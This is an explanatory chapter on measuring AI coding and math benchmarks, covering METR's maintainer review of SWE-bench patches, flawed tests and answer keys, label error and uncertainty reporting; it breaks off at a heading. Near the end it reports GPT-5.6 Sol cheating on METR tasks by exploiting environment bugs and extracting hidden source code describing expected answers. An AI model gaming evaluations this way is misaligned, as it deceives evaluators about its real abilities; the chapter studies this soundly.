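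SWE-bench Verified, long a standard benchmark for AI coding systems, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), someone reported each problem (in an *issue*), and a developer fixed it with a change to the code (a *patch*). One of the project's *maintainers*, who decide what goes into the code, then accepted, or *merged*, the patch.

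The AI system gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It writes its own patch without seeing the human one, and the benchmark runs two groups of tests on the result:

- tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, which check whether the problem is gone;
- tests that passed both before and after the fix, which check that nothing else has broken.

The patch counts as correct only if it passes them all.

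Suppose a calendar program crashes whenever someone adds an event on 29 February. The human fix came with a test that adds such an event and checks only that the program keeps running. An AI system's patch stops the crash by moving the event to 1 March without telling the user. The patch passes the test, even though it causes users to arrive a day late for their events.

In the earlier cases, people judged each item. Here a developer wrote tests to check one fix, and the benchmark uses them to judge patches the developer never saw. A bad patch can pass these tests, as with the calendar, and a good one can fail them, for instance because the tests call a new function by the name the developer chose and the patch uses a different name.

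A maintainer wants to know whether the patch solves the issue and whether other people will be able to read and change the code in five years. If a patch fixes the calendar by copying 200 lines of date-handling code into a second file, it may pass every test, but she will probably send it back.

### Four maintainers review the patches

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how far the two standards differ. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the 500 issues. Judging by the counts in METR's appendix, 265 of these patches had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

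The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches without saying who had written which. The maintainers may sometimes have guessed, because AI models have recognisable habits and the human patches were in the projects' public history. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, so their reviews weren't fully neutral.

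For its main results, METR assumed the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. The 31 failing patches, which METR did not pick at random, give this assumption some support. They covered 27 issues, and a maintainer considered a failing patch valid on only one of them.

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test pass rate. METR then adjusted for how strict the maintainers had been with human patches, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points. These figures imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

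The gap appeared in every project, but its adjusted size ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, with Sphinx at 23. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether pytest's larger gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's own.

A more lenient criterion gave a similar result. METR asked the maintainers how close each patch was to one they would merge. When it counted 80% of the way as a success, the unadjusted gap was still 23.8 points.

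METR also estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Neither number is precise because the benchmark has few long tasks, but the choice of standard clearly makes a large difference.

### What the maintainers objected to

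The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't solve the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor (for example, verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions).

Tests are meant to check that a patch solves the issue without breaking other code. If a patch passes but fails on either count, the test result is wrong, much like a label error. A better test could catch either mistake, for example by checking which day the calendar event ends up on. But if a patch works and is badly written, the passing result is correct. The maintainer rejected the patch under a different standard, so more tests of what the program does would not resolve the disagreement.

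The maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the issue. With Claude 4 Opus, more patches passed the tests but were rejected for code quality, so the share the maintainers accepted hardly rose. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. This improvement barely showed in the test score, since 60 of the reviewed Claude 4 Opus patches had passed the tests, compared with 63 of those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

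METR does not conclude that the models cannot pass review. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also remove many of the quality problems. The maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

The study is better evidence about the size of the gap than about how it changes over time. Maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR calls this weak evidence. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its successors may do better or worse with maintainers.

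### Dividing by 68%

Projects had already merged all 47 human patches, but METR's maintainers accepted only 32 of them, about 68%. METR treats this rate as the highest any author could expect and divides a model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, METR reports 34/68, or 50%. The same adjustment leaves test scores unchanged because every human patch passes the tests.

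The 50% means that the maintainers accepted the model's attempts half as often as they accepted human patches. It is harder to defend as an estimate that half of the attempts deserved merging, because that assumes the maintainers wrongly rejected 32% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accepted a bad one.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts. The tests pass 60 of them, and the maintainers accept 34. If the maintainers reject 32% of good patches and every bad one, 50 of the attempts were good. If they still reject 32% of good patches but accept one in five of the bad patches that passed the tests, about 46 were good.

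The rejections of human patches may not be mistakes either. Projects change their conventions, and Brand and Denain found that half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier. A maintainer who rejects an old patch because the project now handles warnings differently would reject it again on a second review. An AI patch with the same fault isn't fit to merge today, but dividing by 68% still gives the model credit for it.

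Some of the rejections look like close calls. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so they must have rejected some they considered nearly ready. METR could have learned more by asking maintainers to review the same patches again without seeing their earlier decisions, as the archivist Roger Christman did with the Virginia emails. Two scikit-learn maintainers could also have reviewed the same patches independently, but METR divided the patches between them.

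The 68% may also be the wrong divisor for AI patches. Models tend to pass the tests on easier issues, while METR drew the human patches at random from all 95 issues. If maintainers accept 80% of human patches on the easier issues, dividing by 68% makes the models' adjusted score too high.

Even if the method is right, 47 patches are too few to estimate the divisor precisely. With 32 of 47 accepted, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 54% to 80%. METR acknowledges that its error bars omit this uncertainty. The table shows how it affects a model at 34% and the average gap.

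| Maintainers' true acceptance of human patches | A model's 34% becomes | Average gap between tests and maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 63% | about 15 points |
| 68% (METR's figure) | 50% | 24 points |
| 80% | 43% | about 29 points |
| No adjustment | 34% | 35 points |

The gap remains in every row, so METR's main warning holds. An adjusted score of 50% for one model is much less certain, because it could be anything from 43% to 63% even before we count the uncertainty in the 34%. METR's error bars also don't account for the choice of maintainers, and a different four might have been stricter or more lenient.

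### A merged patch can still be wrong

A maintainer has the final say on whether a patch goes in, but she can make a mistake. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 patches that AI agents had written to make programs faster and that projects had merged. Only 18 delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Most of the patches came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the patch had helped.

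Faults can also surface after a merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged submissions by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human submissions to the same projects. If one in ten human submissions needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' submissions would too. At the time of the merge, little distinguished the submissions that would later need a fix from the rest.

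Maintainers' verdicts are therefore a better guide than tests to what a project will accept, but they can be wrong about whether the code works, and they are expensive. One response is to write down the maintainers' standard once and apply it to many patches, as the company Cognition did in June 2026 for its benchmark FrontierCode, with criteria from more than 20 maintainers. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, the best model scored 13.4% on the hardest problems, which Hyrax takes to mean that maintainers would reject the other 86.6%. That would follow only if maintainers who read the patches afresh agreed with the verdicts based on the criteria, and Webber's students show that people can apply a written standard quite differently from its author.

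### Tests that fail correct patches

METR's study mostly concerns patches that passed when perhaps they shouldn't have. OpenAI looked for the opposite fault in SWE-bench Verified, which it had created in 2024 from problems in an older benchmark. Three software developers had reviewed each problem to remove unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the problems (59.4%).

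In 49 of these, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One issue was a request for pylint, a tool for checking Python code, to take account of type hints (notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds) when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue's description. A patch that works but uses a different name fails at the import, before any diagram is checked.

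In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. For example, a patch to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark describes only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two. The last seven problems had other flaws.

If the standard is "solve the issue as described", failing these patches is a plain error. But the 59.4% rate of flawed problems doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed. A test that rejects correct patches is one reason for a strong model to fail, so flawed problems were bound to be more common in this group. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. If 5% of those were flawed too, the total would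 be about 100 problems, or 20%.

Selecting frequent failures also makes overly lenient tests harder to find, because a problem looks solved when a bad patch passes. This is another case of one-sided re-reading. METR's main sample has the opposite bias because it contains only passes. The two studies show that the tests reject some good patches and accept some bad ones, but their results can't be combined into an overall error rate.

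In 2025, Brand and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, had made a much lower estimate, that 5–10% of the problems were flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved and found 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved problems gave about 6%, and extending it to problems that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%. They judged strictly to get an upper limit, but OpenAI's minimum is higher than that limit.

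Part of the explanation may be that a model can solve an unfair problem if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some problems or their human fixes. So a system's success on a problem is weak evidence that the problem was fair, and a higher score may come from memorized human patches, much as a system in an earlier example topped the table because its mistakes matched those in the labels.

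Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks the benchmark as "Flawed", although it still repeats the 5–10% estimate.

### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

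This percentage, unlike the 59.4%, refers to the whole public set of 731 tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated those, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4%). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody re-read the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, so the estimate misses any faults in them. The engineers saw the filter's analysis only after forming their own view, which made their verdicts more independent, but they still knew the tasks were suspect.

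The audit also counted tests that check too little. Engineers gave this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews. The engineers and agents may have judged thoroughness differently, and OpenAI's standard would have to specify how thorough a test should be before anyone could call either count right.

The best published pass rate on the public tasks was 80.3%. If 30% of those tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Some broken tasks have lenient tests, which are easy to pass. Others require details that a model could get right only by guessing or by having seen the original code.

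The data company Datacurve drew 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random, had ten model set-ups attempt each one three times, and asked an AI judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones.

The random sample improves on OpenAI's design because it includes tasks that nobody suspected and can reveal errors in both directions. But Datacurve was promoting a rival benchmark, and its judge was itself an AI model. The 24% figure also doesn't fit the best scores. If the tests rejected that share of every system's correct patches, a perfect system would score 76%, below the 80.3% that a real one achieved. Either these 30 tasks were worse than average, the judge made mistakes, or the leading systems were better than others at satisfying unfair tests.

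Some faulty tests can be spotted without a judge. One task in *SWE-bench Pro* involves a rule called "is not one of", which should be true when a value is missing from a list. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* points out that the test expects "false" for the value 3 and a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, even though 3 is not in the list. The original developers had made a mistake and later fixed it, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests.

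### Mathematics and its answer keys

Most mistakes in a mathematics answer key can be exposed in the same way. Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers between 1 and 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6, and the key gives 41. There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, but adding them counts the eight multiples of 12 twice. The right answer is 33, regardless of the key writer's reputation.

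FrontierMath is a collection of math problems from Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, usually a number or a formula, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

Even so, the key was often wrong or the problem defective. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them before it published new scores. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, it addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. That percentage is a share of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified.

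Objective answers don't guarantee an accurate key, but they make it possible to settle disputes about it. If a model and the key disagree about a number, a mathematician can work through the proof and show which is right, though that may take days. There may be no comparable way to settle a disagreement between a test suite and a maintainer about copied code.

However, a proof can't settle the answer to a vague question. In the example above, someone could take "between 1 and 100" to exclude 100, which is a multiple of 4, and answer 32. Arithmetic rules out 41 but can't establish whether 32 or 33 is correct, so the author has to reword the problem.

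Grading whole proofs instead of final answers also takes judgement. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who spent two days at Harvard grading AI-written proofs. They accepted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, the standard many journals use for "accept with minor revisions". Even when a step is provably false, how easy it is to repair is a matter of degree. Some proofs were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

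### Comparing with older scores

After the FrontierMath correction, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models ranked in a similar order but all scored higher. We would expect this if the old key had often marked correct answers wrong. It also fits Voorhees's finding that changes in labels affect rankings less than absolute scores.

A rise from an old score to a new one therefore reflects changes in both the models and the test. In *FrontierMath v2* (2026), the consultancy Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the hardest group of problems before the correction and 72.5% afterwards, and attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems. But the two figures come from different runs, and the correction would have to have been extraordinarily favourable to explain the rise. Epoch corrected 12 of the group's 50 problems and removed seven. Even if GPT-5.5 had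 missed all 19 before and got all 12 corrected ones right afterwards, its score would have risen only to about 70%.

The set-up can change scores as well. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded the tools and limits it gives models on SWE-bench Verified, and models did significantly better on the same problems. Epoch also leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its computers. Comparing a newer model's score with one from before the upgrade can't show how far models have advanced, even though both scores are labeled SWE-bench Verified.

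To compare old and new models fairly, an evaluator has to score both on the same corrected problems. Suppose a 2025 model scored 40% on the old problems and a 2026 model scores 60% on the corrected ones. If the 2025 model scores 52% on the corrected problems, the 2026 model leads by 8 points, not 20.

An evaluator can sometimes rescore an old model on a corrected benchmark without running the model again. If the correction changes only the tests or the answer key, she can regrade the model's original patches or answers, provided someone kept them. If it changes the question, the original answers no longer apply and she needs to run the old model again, but its developer may have withdrawn it.

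## How to report a score and the uncertainty in its standard

An evaluator who scores every system on the same corrected items still has to tell readers how far to trust the scores. Suppose the shop tests its complaint classifier again on 1,000 customer messages, and the classifier matches 940 of the gold labels. The shop can call it "94% accurate" only if the messages resemble the rest of its mail, the clerks who labelled them made few mistakes, and the shop's definition of a complaint clearly includes or excludes nearly every message.

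### Three sources of uncertainty

*Sampling uncertainty* comes from the choice of items, since another 1,000 messages would have given a slightly different score. If a share *p* of *n* randomly drawn items match, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 94% score here, it is √(0.94 × 0.06/1,000), or 0.75 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, which papers usually report, extends two standard errors either side of the score, from 92.5% to 95.5%. Four times as many messages would halve the interval's width.

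Label error doesn't shrink as the test set grows. If the clerks misjudge 3% of 1,000 messages, they will probably misjudge 3% of 100,000. JCGM's 2008 guide describes the same problem for an instrument that adds an unknown but constant offset to every reading. Averaging more readings reduces the random scatter but not the offset. An evaluator can estimate label error with a neutral re-read, and more precisely with a larger one, but only better judging reduces it.

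Definitional uncertainty comes from items whose correct label is arguable. If the thickness of a sheet of material is defined without specifying where on the sheet to measure it, JCGM suggests measuring at several places and using the spread to estimate the uncertainty. An evaluator can do much the same by scoring one set of answers under each reasonable reading of the standard and using the spread of the scores.

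| Source | How to estimate it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Standard error | More items |
| Label error | Neutral re-read | Better judges, or more careful judging |
| Definition | Scores under different readings | A sharper definition |

A score can have a narrow confidence interval and still be very misleading. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) analysed human and model ratings of classroom teaching quality. One family of models achieved results that looked "super-human" on standard measures, but methods that allowed for unreliable labels revealed spurious correlations and racial biases in both the human and model ratings. Adding more lessons with the same kind of labels would only have made the high scores look more certain.

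### Re-reading the agreements too

Suppose version 2 of the shop's standard defines a complaint as "a message from a customer who is dissatisfied with an order". One customer writes, "The mug came a day late, but I love it." This is a complaint on a broad reading, where any expression of dissatisfaction is enough, but not on a narrow reading, where the customer has to be dissatisfied overall.

The shop gives a new reader all 60 messages where the classifier and the label disagreed, plus 200 drawn at random from the 940 where they agreed. She sees them in random order, without the labels or the classifier's answers. She marks each one "complaint", "not a complaint" or "arguable", and cites the words in the standard that support her decision. The shop then compares her decisions with the classifier's answers.

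| | Messages | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Arguable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements, all re-read | 60 | 24 | 21 | 15 |
| Agreements, re-read sample | 200 | 190 | 4 | 6 |
| Agreements, scaled up | 940 | 893 | 18.8 | 28.2 |
| Whole set | 1,000 | 917 | 39.8 | 43.2 |

In 24 of the disagreements, the label was wrong and the classifier was right. Correcting those labels raises the number of correct answers from 940 to 964, or 96.4%. Counting the 15 arguable answers as correct too gives 979, or 97.9%.

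Both figures are too high because, as in the chlamydia trials, every agreement still counts as correct. If we assume nothing about the agreements, the re-read so far shows only that the classifier was right at least 24 times and wrong at least 21 times, so its true score could be anywhere from 2.4% to 97.9%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calls such limits *identification bounds* and distinguishes them from confidence intervals because the bounds involve no probability.

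The random sample of agreements greatly narrows the uncertainty. Each of the 200 sampled messages represents 940/200 = 4.7 agreements. The four on which the label and the classifier made the same mistake represent 4 × 4.7 = 18.8 shared errors, the six arguable ones represent 28.2 arguable cases, and the remaining 190 represent 893 correct answers.

- If every arguable answer counts as wrong, the classifier has 893 + 24 = 917 correct answers, or 91.7%.
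- If every arguable answer counts as correct, it has 917 + 15 + 28.2 = 960.2, or 96.0%.

The one-sided figures were 4.7 and 1.9 points too high. They also missed the bad labels among the agreements, which we estimate from the sample at about 19. Adding the 24 found among the disagreements, roughly 4.3% of all the labels are wrong.

No sensible reading of the standard would make the classifier wrong about every arguable message, so 91.7% and 96.0% are outer limits. To find the score under a particular reading, the shop has to check the classifier's answers. Suppose all the arguable messages resemble the one about the mug, and the classifier answered "complaint" to 10 of the 15 among the disagreements and to 5 of the 6 in the sample. The classifier would then have 917 + 10 + (5 × 4.7) = 950.5 correct answers, or 95.1%, under the broad reading, and 917 + 5 + (1 × 4.7) = 926.7, or 92.7%, under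 the narrow one.

### The sampling error of the 200

Another 200 agreements might have contained two shared errors, or seven. Each extra one would lower all of these scores by 0.47 points. If a share *p* of the *n* sampled agreements count as correct, out of *N* agreements that make up a share *w* of the whole set, the standard error of the score is

*w* × √((1 − *n*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* − 1)).

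This is the usual formula for sampling without replacement. The factor 1 − *n*/*N* shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the full 940. If arguable answers count as wrong, *p* is 190/200 = 0.95, and the standard error is 0.94 × √(0.787 × 0.0475/199), or 1.3 points. The disagreements add nothing to the standard error because the shop re-read them all.

| Treatment of arguable messages | Score | 95% interval |
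|---|---|---|
| All answers wrong | 91.7% | 89.2–94.2% |
| Narrow reading | 92.7% | 90.3–95.1% |
| Broad reading | 95.1% | 93.2–96.9% |
| All answers correct | 96.0% | 94.4–97.6% |

These intervals are approximate, especially when the sample contains few errors. The bottom row is based on only four shared errors, and an exact calculation for it gives an interval of about 93.5% to 97.2%.

The intervals also describe only these 1,000 messages. To cover future messages of the same kind, the shop has to add the uncertainty from sampling the 1,000. In the top row, that uncertainty has a standard error of 0.87 points. Combining it with the interval's existing standard error of 1.29 gives √(1.29² + 0.87²) = 1.56, which widens the margin from 2.5 points to about 3.

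Re-reading the other 740 agreements would remove the re-read's sampling error, but the gap between the broad and narrow readings would probably still be about 2.4 points.

An evaluator who can re-read only a few answers can improve the estimate by choosing them carefully. Choi and colleagues group a model's answers by its stated confidence, sample at random within each group and weight the results by group size. In their simulation on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, the typical error in estimated accuracy with 200 checked answers was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of checks and 2.5 points when larger groups got proportionally more. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because the method uses it only to group the answers.

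### When the check makes mistakes

So far we have treated the new reader's verdicts as correct, but she can make mistakes too. If we know how often she does, we can correct for it.

Let *s* be the chance that she marks a correct answer as correct, and *a* the chance that she marks a wrong answer as correct. If the system's true accuracy is *t*, she marks this share of its answers as correct:

*r* = *st* + *a*(1 − *t*).

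Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*r* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

Suppose a grader marks 90% of answers correct, accepting 97% of the correct answers (*s* = 0.97) and 10% of the wrong ones (*a* = 0.10). The true accuracy is then (0.90 − 0.10)/(0.97 − 0.10) = 0.80/0.87, or 92.0%. As a check, if 920 of 1,000 answers are correct, she accepts about 892 of those and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, for a total of 900, or 90%.

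*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. METR's division by 68% for strict maintainers is the special case where *s* is 0.68 and *a* is zero.

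The formula works only under these assumptions:

- Every answer is either correct or wrong.
- The checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, so *s* is greater than *a*.
- Someone has measured *s* and *a* on answers whose correctness is already established.
- The checker is just as reliable on this system's answers as on the ones used to measure her.

The last assumption often fails when an evaluator compares two systems. Suppose system A is right 90% of the time and system B 89%, but B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the checker accepts 30% of them and only 10% of A's. The checker then marks 88.3% of A's answers correct and 89.6% of B's. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 90.0% for A and 91.5% for B. This increases B's false lead from 1.3 to 1.5 points, and the evaluator would choose the worse system.

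Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. He used language models to grade answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to MMLU-Pro questions. On biology questions, one judge's *s* − *a* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected scores ranked the wrong model first with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring and reporting *s* − *a* for each model before relying on a correction.

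The error rates are also estimates. If someone measured *s* on 100 correct answers and *a* on 100 wrong ones, and *r* comes from 1,000 answers, the approximation from Choi and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about 4.2 points either side of 92.0%. With a million answers instead of 1,000, it would still be about 3.6 points either side, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small test of the checker. A small gap between *s* and *a* makes the interval much wider, because any error in *r* is multiplied by 1/(*s* − *a*).

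Choi and colleagues found that having people test an AI judge and then letting it mark the answers rarely took fewer human labels than having people check a random sample. On MMLU-Pro, the judge needed fewer labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and system, even under idealised conditions, and on a similar exam with images it never did. A judge can look accurate and still be of little use here, like the system that never answered "complaint". One that accepted all of GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers would be right about 80.5% of the time but would catch no errors.

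The formula can't remove definitional uncertainty, because *s* and *a* depend on a decision about which answers are correct. Suppose that of 1,000 answers, 880 are clearly correct, 70 clearly wrong and 50 arguable. The checker marks 900 as correct (854 of the clearly correct answers, 7 of the clearly wrong ones and 39 of the arguable ones), so *r* is 90%.

| Arguable answers count as | *s* | *a* | Corrected accuracy |
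|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 893/930 = 0.960 | 7/70 = 0.100 | 93.0% |
| Wrong | 854/880 = 0.970 | 46/120 = 0.383 | 88.0% |

The formula gives the right answer in both rows. An evaluator who publishes only one row chose one interpretation of the standard, perhaps without noticing, when she decided how to test the checker.

### One interval or several scores?

JCGM's 2008 guide lists an incomplete definition of the quantity being measured as one source of uncertainty. The guide expresses the uncertainty from each source as a standard deviation, then combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

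The shop could combine both sources of uncertainty into one margin. Its broad and narrow scores are 2.4 points apart, so their standard deviation is 1.2 points if it treats the two readings as equally likely. For a score halfway between them, the sampling error of the re-read is about 1.0 point. The combined uncertainty is √(1.2² + 1.0²), or about 1.56 points. Doubling that gives a margin of 3.1 points, so the shop would report the halfway score as 93.9%, plus or minus 3.1 points.

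JCGM warns against treating the largest conceivable error as a standard deviation in such a sum. If the shop used half the distance between its outer limits, about 2.2 points, the margin would grow to 4.7 points and no longer have a clear meaning.

A single interval is convenient, and it suits cases where the missing detail actually varies in use. A buyer of the sheet of material may clamp it at any point, so the spread of thicknesses describes what she will find. If the shop's clerks read the standard in different ways and messages reach them at random, 93.9% is a fair estimate of how often the classifier will match a careful clerk.

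But a shop that is about to choose one reading needs to know the score under each. Suppose a rival classifier scores 93.2% on the broad reading and 94.6% on the narrow one. Its average is also 93.9%, so the two classifiers look equal on the combined figures. Yet the shop's own classifier leads by 1.9 points on the broad reading and trails by 1.9 points on the narrow one, so the shop's choice of reading should decide which classifier it uses.

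Metrologists disagree about how uncertainty relates to incomplete definitions. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), an introduction to the older guidance, describes measurement uncertainty as doubt about "the true value" of the quantity being measured. Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, object that this covers only quantities with a single true value, whereas most everyday quantities have some definitional uncertainty. They want to keep and generalize the older definition, which refers to the spread of values that someone could reasonably attribute to the quantity.

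Reporting a separate score for each reading is acceptable on either view. Once the shop chooses the broad reading, "the share of correct answers" has a single true value for these messages, or very nearly. Anyone who prefers the older definition can then see from the gap between the scores how much the original wording left open. For gold labels, separate scores are usually the better choice, and the report can add a combined interval when someone needs one number.

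### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of reading can matter far more than it does for the shop. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this figure depends on how long the tasks would take a person, not on how long the model can keep running.

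GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
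|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval for METR's usual rule doesn't include either of the other estimates. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" wouldn't know that another way of counting gives a result more than 20 times as large.

Each treatment measures something different. Counting cheating as failure shows which tasks the model will complete within the rules. Excluding cheating attempts comes closer to measuring what the model could do if it worked honestly, since a cheating attempt doesn't show whether an honest one would have succeeded. But excluding them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. Counting cheating as success shows how often the model can get a passing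 mark by any means, which is a poor guide to its skill at software work.

METR also had to detect the cheating. An attempt that nobody recognised as cheating would count as an honest success in every row. More careful checking could correct that label error, but it wouldn't settle how to count an attempt that everyone agrees was cheating, because that depends on the definition of success.

METR published all three treatments and said that none of the figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Publishing all three treatments is much more useful than giving one interval from 5 hours to more than 270 hours.

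### When old systems need a new score

JCGM says in a note to its definition of definitional uncertainty that "any change in the descriptive detail leads to another definitional uncertainty." A revised standard therefore needs a new version number and a new estimate of how many of its items are arguable.

Suppose the shop adopts the broad reading as version 3, so that any expression of dissatisfaction makes a message a complaint. The message about the mug is now clearly a complaint, but sarcastic messages may still be arguable, so the shop can't assume that version 3 has no definitional uncertainty. It also has to find the messages whose labels need to change. That includes checking the 740 agreements nobody re-read, since the sample suggests that about 22 of them are arguable.

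If a new classifier then scores 96.0% under version 3, the shop should compare that with the old classifier's estimated 95.1%, not with its original 94.0%. Sampling error in the re-read could account for the remaining lead of 0.9 points.

Old systems need a new score before anyone compares them with newer ones if, since the old test, the evaluator has

- changed the standard in a way that could alter the right answer to any item in the set;
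- corrected labels, including after a ruling on an arguable item;
- changed how to count special cases, such as cheating or unreadable items.

If a change might affect only a few items, the evaluator can check those first. If none of the right answers change, the old scores still hold. Otherwise she should rescore every system in the comparison, including those nobody has complained about. A small revision may well shift the scores without changing the order of the systems, but she can't be sure without rescoring, especially when the top scores are close.

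An old score can still stand on its own, as long as whoever quotes it names the version.

### A model results statement

JCGM's 2023 guide recommends giving all the information that a result's intended use requires, in a form its recipient can understand. For the shop's classifier, a few short paragraphs are enough:

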